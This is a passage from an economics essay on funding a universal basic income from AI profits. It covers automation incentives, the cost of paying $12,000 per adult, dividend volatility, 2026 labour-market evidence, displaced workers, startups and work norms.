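A UBI raises every firm's sales, but it doesn't change a firm's choice about replacing workers, because people get it whether or not they have a job. Replacing one more worker still saves the firm $40,000 and costs it $1,750 in sales. A 50% tax on profits doesn't change the choice either, because it halves both the gain and the loss. If higher sales attract new firms, the problem gets worse, because each firm loses less in sales per layoff. With 20 firms, each would lose only $875.

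Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend taxing each automated job by the amount of lost sales that falls on other firms, which is $15,750 in this example. Korinek and Lockwood warn that taxing robots or computing hardware discourages useful investment. Whether a tax on automation helps or hurts depends on whether layoffs reduce total spending by as much as the example assumes.

Several assumptions make the loss large. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spend some, the excess automation shrinks but doesn't disappear. The result also depends on laid-off workers ending up poorer. If they found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The model covers one industry for one period and has no central bank that could try to keep total spending steady.

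Output in the basic model is fixed, so lower spending reduces prices and customers get the same goods for less. The model counts the lower prices as a loss to firms but not as a gain to customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a related problem, which is that their measure understates how much people can buy when AI raises output.

The result for a UBI also assumes a fixed payment. A dividend that paid a share of profits would work like the profit-sharing plan that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas analyze separately, because layoffs that reduced profits would also reduce the dividend and the spending it supports. But even if workers received all the profits in the ten-firm example, the gap between $38,250 and $22,500 would shrink by only about 9%.

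The model also leaves out the income effect. If a UBI led some people to quit or hold out for higher pay, wages would rise, and firms would save more by replacing workers. A UBI could then increase automation instead of leaving it unchanged.

### What $12,000 for every adult would cost

According to the US Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026), the United States had 269.8 million adults in July 2025. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost:

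269.8 million × $12,000 ≈ $3.24 trillion

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. If the companies handed over all of it, each adult would get about $370 a year. Revenue would have to grow 32-fold, or double five times, to pay each adult $12,000 a year.

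AI companies have to pay for chips, electricity and staff, so they could not give households all their revenue. If a quarter of revenue were profit and households received all of it, the companies would need about $13 trillion in revenue to fund the transfer, 130 times what they earn now. At the same profit margin and current revenue, a 5% stake, the size Anthropic has committed to its fund, would pay each adult less than $5 a year.

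The two labs' revenue is too narrow a base, because AI profits will also go to chipmakers, data center owners and companies that use AI well. The American economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year. In most of his simulations, Wossnig assumes that AI rent equals about an eighth of a country's output. At that level, American AI rent would be roughly $4 trillion a year, and the payment would take about four fifths of that. To cover the payment, a fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need about $81 trillion in assets.

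Dynan and colleagues calculate that a more generous program that paid every adult and child $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest.

### A payment that rises and falls with AI profits

An AI dividend could insure workers if it rose when AI lowered their wages. Korinek and Lockwood make this case for public ownership. If AI progress stalls, publicly owned shares pay little, but most people still have jobs. If AI takes over much of the work, wages and the taxes on them become a smaller part of the economy, while the shares are likely to pay more.

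The AI industry could also crash and cause job losses in other industries. The table compares a fixed $12,000 with a dividend that averages $12,000 over three hypothetical years.

| | Wages | Wages plus fixed payment | AI dividend | Wages plus AI dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces many workers and profits soar | $20,000 | $32,000 | $22,000 | $42,000 |
| An ordinary year | $40,000 | $52,000 | $12,000 | $52,000 |
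| AI companies crash and cause a recession | $30,000 | $42,000 | $2,000 | $32,000 |

The dividend helps most when AI replaces workers and fails them in the crash. Its effect on the variability of income follows from:

Var(W + D) = Var(W) + Var(D) + 2Cov(W, D)

W is wages, D is the dividend, and Cov(W, D) is their covariance, which is negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. The dividend makes total income steadier only if Cov(W, D) is below −½Var(D). Because the dividend itself varies, it can make total income less steady even if it tends to rise when wages fall. In the three years in the table, the covariance is exactly −½Var(D), so the dividend makes total income neither more nor less steady.

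AI profits are too new for anyone to know whether they will rise or fall when wages fall. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, mass layoffs can reduce the profits of the firms that use AI, so a fund that owned those firms might pay less just when workers needed more. A crash would also be a bad time for founders to lose the income meant to protect them if their businesses failed.

A fund can reduce swings in its payments by holding shares in many industries and basing each payment on several years of profits, as Alaska's formula once did. But other industries may not gain when AI replaces workers, and payments based on a five-year average would rise slowly even if wages fell quickly.

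### A payment that politicians can stop

People also have to judge whether the payments will last. At the interest rate used earlier for lottery prizes, a secure $12,000 a year through age 80 is worth about $290,000 to a 45-year-old. If they think there is a 10% chance each year that the government will end the program for good, the same income is worth about $97,000.

Someone who plans ahead and doubts the income will last would treat it much like a temporary pilot payment, so it would have less effect on their work and their willingness to take risks. People who spend money as it arrives might react much the same whether or not they expected the payments to last, until the payments stopped. Early results from a national program could understate its eventual effects, because some people would wait to see whether it survived.

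Dynan and colleagues argue that public ownership would be harder to reverse than a tax, which the president and a narrow majority in Congress can change. Growiec and colleagues add that private owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for a UBI that grew more slowly than their profits. Public ownership doesn't guarantee the payment, though. Alaska has kept its fund, but its legislature now decides each year how much to pay out. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take back, although a later government could still tax what they earn.

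## What changes when AI reduces the demand for human work

Most people in the pilots and lottery studies could get a job if they wanted one, so those who stayed home were often giving up paid work. If AI did much of that work instead, extra money would still make people want more free time. But the hours they gave up might have produced little, and some people would already have no paid work.

### One transfer at three wages

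The worker in the budget equation earns $20 an hour, works 160 hours a month and pays a quarter of their earnings in tax. Suppose an AI fund pays this worker $1,000 a month and the marginal propensity to earn (MPE) is 0.3, close to the estimates for pilot households and for lottery winners on low incomes. Suppose also that without the transfer the worker would put in 160 hours at any wage, as the estimates for middle earners suggest, and that the wage equals the value of what an hour of work produces. Then:

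Hours lost = MPE × T / w

Output lost = w × hours lost = MPE × T

| What AI does to the wage | Hourly wage | Hours with the transfer | Output lost per month | Share of the worker's output | Monthly income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 | 145 | $300 | 9% | $3,175 |
| Raises it by half | $30 | 150 | $300 | 6% | $4,375 |
| Halves it | $10 | 130 | $300 | 19% | $1,975 |
| Leaves no acceptable job | – | 0 | $0 | – | $1,000 |

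Wages can rise if AI makes people more productive. A nurse whose AI system writes up her notes can see more patients in a shift, so a hospital may pay more for her time. With the cash transfer, she works ten hours less than she otherwise would, but her work is still worth $4,500 a month, up from $3,200 before AI.

When the wage halves from $20 to $10, the worker gives up 30 hours instead of 15. The lost output is still $300, because each hour produced only $10, though the drop in hours would look alarming in employment statistics. If AI has raised total output, $300 is also a smaller share of it. A low wage often means that the employer has another way to get the job done. If a machine can do an hour of the work for $10, an hour of human work can't be worth much more than that to the employer.

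This result depends on the MPE staying at 0.3, which is uncertain at the lower wage because the transfer equals 83% of the worker's take-home pay. OpenResearch's payments raised household income by only about 40%.

Now suppose a machine can do the work for $3 an hour. American employers generally can't pay less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25, so nobody hires the worker, and the income effect of the transfer has no hours to reduce. If the law did allow a wage of $3, full-time work would bring home only $360 a month. A person with rent due might take the job without the transfer and might turn it down with the transfer, but the economy would lose at most $480 of output a month.

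All three cases can exist in the same economy, and a universal payment would reach the nurse as well as people who have lost their jobs to AI. If many nurses retired early, patients would wait longer until higher pay brought in replacements. Lost hours therefore matter most in jobs AI can't do, and a national average could hide a shortage in those jobs. An hour of work can also be worth more than its wage, particularly in care work, because of the benefit to patients and their families.

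### Jobs in late 2026

American employers still want most people who are looking for work. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The rate fell by a tenth of a point partly because about 178,000 people left the labor force. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought the country was at or near full employment, but Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union saw a "low hire, low fire" economy with little opportunity for newcomers.

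The unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but have stopped looking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that 6.0 million people outside the labor force wanted a job in October. Counting them as unemployed would raise that month's rate from 4.1% to 7.4%. But only 448,000 of them had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them, and the survey has no question about whether AI was the reason.

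The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research groups, estimate that the country has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the researchers attribute the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and think higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The estimate depends on the old trend being a good guide to the present. If white-collar job growth would have slowed by about 0.6 percentage points a year anyway, for example because the workforce was aging, nearly all of the shortfall would disappear.

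Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 200,000 people a month nationwide who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 because employers closed, moved, cut positions or had too little work. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman also modeled the overall effect, not limited to announced layoffs, and estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries as of June.

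The count could also be too high, because companies have a reason to blame AI for layoffs. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoff announcements, told WorldatWork that the market "appears to be rewarding companies that mention it". His firm's monthly count of cuts blamed on AI fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, even though AI had not become less capable. Meanwhile, Goldman estimates that construction linked to data centers employs 319,000 more people than the normal trend predicts, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

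The clearest sign of falling demand is among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI can do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

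Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole difference. The difference persists when they leave out technology firms or account for rising interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the trends also began before many people used generative AI, and the difference is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

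So far, AI has affected employment but has barely changed base pay. The case in which wages fall by half therefore doesn't describe the United States in 2026. Young people trying to enter occupations exposed to AI may be closer to the case in which they can find no acceptable job. For most other Americans, the job market in which the cash transfer pilots took place is still a reasonable guide.

That could change quickly in a recession. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Goldman's finding that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns. If they do the same with AI, a few years of low unemployment would be weak evidence of how many jobs it will eventually replace.

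### People whose work didn't come back

People who lose a long-held job often earn less for the rest of their careers. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, writing for The Hamilton Project, estimate the typical loss at 15% to 25% of yearly earnings, or about $220,000 by retirement. The loss is smaller for people who find similar work and much larger for those who have to change industry or occupation. AI could make similar work hard to find, because if one employer replaces its bookkeepers with AI, its competitors probably will too.

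Laid-off workers lose more earnings when unemployment is high. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) found that American men who lost a long-held job in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. If companies do wait for a recession to replace people with AI, many of those people will lose their jobs when doing so reduces their earnings most.

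The first people to lose AI-exposed jobs seem to be struggling more than other displaced workers. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that they took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The comparison is by occupation, so not all of them lost their jobs because of AI. Pay is also getting worse for displaced workers in general. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 49% of long-tenured workers who lost a full-time job and found another were earning at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier.

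Import competition shows what people do when a whole industry shrinks. David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues (2014) followed American manufacturing workers from 1992 to 2007, as imports from China grew. They compared workers at the 75th percentile of exposure with workers at the 25th. Over the whole period, the more exposed workers lost an additional 46% of one year's earnings. They also spent about half a month longer with disability benefits as their main income. That average is small, but it combines many people who never claimed with some who claimed for years.

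In 2013, Autor, Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that import competition raised spending on disability benefits in the affected areas more than 30 times as much as it raised spending on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program meant for workers who lose their jobs to trade. Disability insurance had in practice become a long-term income for some people whose skills employers no longer wanted. It serves that purpose poorly because recipients can lose their benefits if they earn more than roughly $1,700 a month. An AI-funded income would let them take a job without that risk.

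Disability benefits keep some people from working. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) studied applicants who would get benefits from a lenient examiner but not from a strict one. Even in this group, which is healthier than most recipients, employment would have been only 28 percentage points higher without the benefits.

People who lose a job to imports or automation face lower wages, are often older than pilot recipients, and did not choose to work less. OpenResearch's recipients were between 21 and 40, and the trial raised their income without changing their wages. Evidence from displaced workers shows how falling demand affects earnings, and the pilots show the effects of cash, but neither shows how people would respond to cash after demand for their work had gone.

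A payment of $12,000 a year would cover the loss for someone whose $60,000 income fell by 20%, since they would lose $12,000 before tax and less after tax. It would fall far short of replacing the income of someone who can't find work at all.

Cash alone may also do little to restore earnings. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, which combines training with longer unemployment benefits. Government investigators decide which groups of workers qualify, and some are more lenient than others. Hyman compared similar workers whose cases went to different investigators and found that approval raised earnings by a total of about $50,000 over ten years. The gains came mainly from training, but by the end of the decade approval no longer raised workers' yearly earnings.

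Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recommends both compensating workers and helping them adjust. This makes sense while other jobs exist. Retraining helped factory workers because imports had little effect on most other occupations. A course in bookkeeping or basic programming would help someone less today if AI could already do that work.

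Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, wants governments to use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services instead of relying on cash. That would keep people in work that machines do badly, and the results from Marienthal and the refugee camps suggest that some would value the job for more than its pay. But some people who lose their jobs, such as a 58-year-old machinist, may not want to do care work or may not be good at it.

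### Cheaper to start a business, and cheaper to copy one

AI can reduce the money a founder needs. Someone who would once have paid $20,000 for software, design and bookkeeping may now get most of that work for a few hundred dollars. In Evans and Jovanovic's model, people with little wealth could then start businesses without a transfer, so cash would do less to relieve a shortage of capital. Cash would still matter for a bakery or a repair shop, which needs ovens or tools.

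But AI makes starting a business cheaper for competitors too. Suppose a local tutoring market produces $300,000 of profit a year, before founders pay themselves. If founders can earn $50,000 a year in a job, new businesses will keep opening until six share the market. If AI reduces that pay to $25,000, businesses will keep opening until there are twelve, and each founder will make $25,000. The number of businesses doubles without any new customers, and the market will shrink if parents start using an AI tutor instead.

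Worse jobs also make business risks more attractive. The founder with logarithmic utility and a $40,000 job turned down a business worth $34,600 to her. If AI cut her salary to $20,000, she would start it without any payment. Even if success paid only $60,000 instead of $120,000, the business would still be worth about $24,500 to her. If more businesses opened after a country introduced an AI dividend, a researcher could easily credit the dividend for an increase that falling wages had caused.

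There is little evidence yet that AI has affected the number of business applications in the United States. People filed about 5.2 million in 2024, compared with 3.5 million in 2019, but most of the increase came in the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Carta, a company that keeps ownership records for startups, reported in 2025 that more than a third of new startups had a single founder, up from less than a quarter in 2019. AI may help people start companies without a cofounder, though this trend also began before the current tools existed.

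Lichtenberg reports that AI's spread has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees, while more than half of those with over 250 expect to use it within six months. The slowdown would be surprising if AI mainly helped tiny companies compete with large ones, since they should then be eager to use it. Small firms may have fewer tasks worth automating, or their owners may use a chatbot without counting it as business use.

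Access to AI may also widen the gap between strong and weak founders. Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 small business owners in Kenya and gave some of them an AI adviser based on GPT-4. On average, the adviser had no effect on business results. Owners who had been doing well improved by 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those who had been struggling did 8% to 10% worse. The weaker owners seem to have asked for help with harder problems. AI has improved greatly since then, so the harm to weaker owners may not last.

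The payroll evidence hints at which founders will keep an advantage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment has fallen among young workers who rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, but risen among experienced workers who rely on knowledge gained through practice. A plumber who knows the old houses in town may be harder to copy than someone selling a budgeting app. A lasting income could still help the plumber buy a van or get through a slow first winter, while it might mostly pay for more attempts by the app developer.

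### Whether people still expect each other to work

Some people work partly because they would be embarrassed not to. Assar Lindbeck, Sten Nyberg and Jörgen Weibull (1999) modeled what happens when this embarrassment depends on how many others live on transfers. In their model the transfer goes only to people who don't work, and a person works if:

u((1 − t)w) > u(T) + μ − v(x)

Here u is the value a person gets from income, w is now the pay for a full-time job, μ is the value of their free time, and v is the stigma of living on a transfer. The stigma falls as x, the share of people living on transfers, rises. When a few people stop working, it becomes easier for others to stop, which in turn makes it easier for still more people.

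If each additional person who stops working leads k others to stop, an initial fall of d in employment eventually becomes:

Total fall = d / (1 − k)

With an initial fall of 4 percentage points and k of 0.4, employment would end up about 6.7 points lower. If k were above one over some range, the country could shift from nearly everyone working to many people not working. Nobody has a good estimate of k for a universal payment. A pilot would miss almost all of this effect, because a thousand recipients spread across two large cities barely change how many of their neighbors work.

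The model needs changes before it applies to an AI-funded income. Everyone would get the payment, including people with jobs, so receiving it would carry no stigma. People might still look down on those who didn't work, but less so if they knew AI had taken the jobs. AI could therefore weaken work norms even in a country without the payment.

A weaker norm of working might be good for people who can't find work. Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployment hurt British people's wellbeing less when more people around them were also unemployed. Those whose wellbeing fell most when they lost their jobs were also the least likely to stay unemployed, which suggests that stigma pushes people back to work. This raises output when there are jobs to return to, but otherwise it just makes people miserable. But a nurse and someone whose job AI has taken may live on the same street, so the norm may weaken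 for both of them, even though the nurse's work is still needed.

Norms could also pass from parents to children. Gordon Dahl, Andreas Kostøl and Magne Mogstad (2014) studied Norwegian parents who appealed after the government refused them disability benefits. Norway assigned the appeals to judges at random, and some judges approved more than others. When a parent won because of a lenient judge, the chance that their adult child would also receive disability benefits rose by 6 percentage points over the next five years and by 12 points after ten.

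This is convincing evidence that one generation's benefits can affect the next, but the cause may not be a weaker work norm. A child who sees a parent win disability benefits may learn that they are a realistic option, whereas nobody would have to apply for a universal payment. The results also come from a benefit that people can lose by working. Children in the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, whose families received money whether or not they worked, stayed in school longer.

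Alaska has had the most time for norms to change. Residents have received a dividend since 1982, long enough for people who got it as babies to have children of their own, and there is no clear sign that fewer residents work. But almost nobody can live on the dividend, so an Alaskan who doesn't want a job still needs another source of income.
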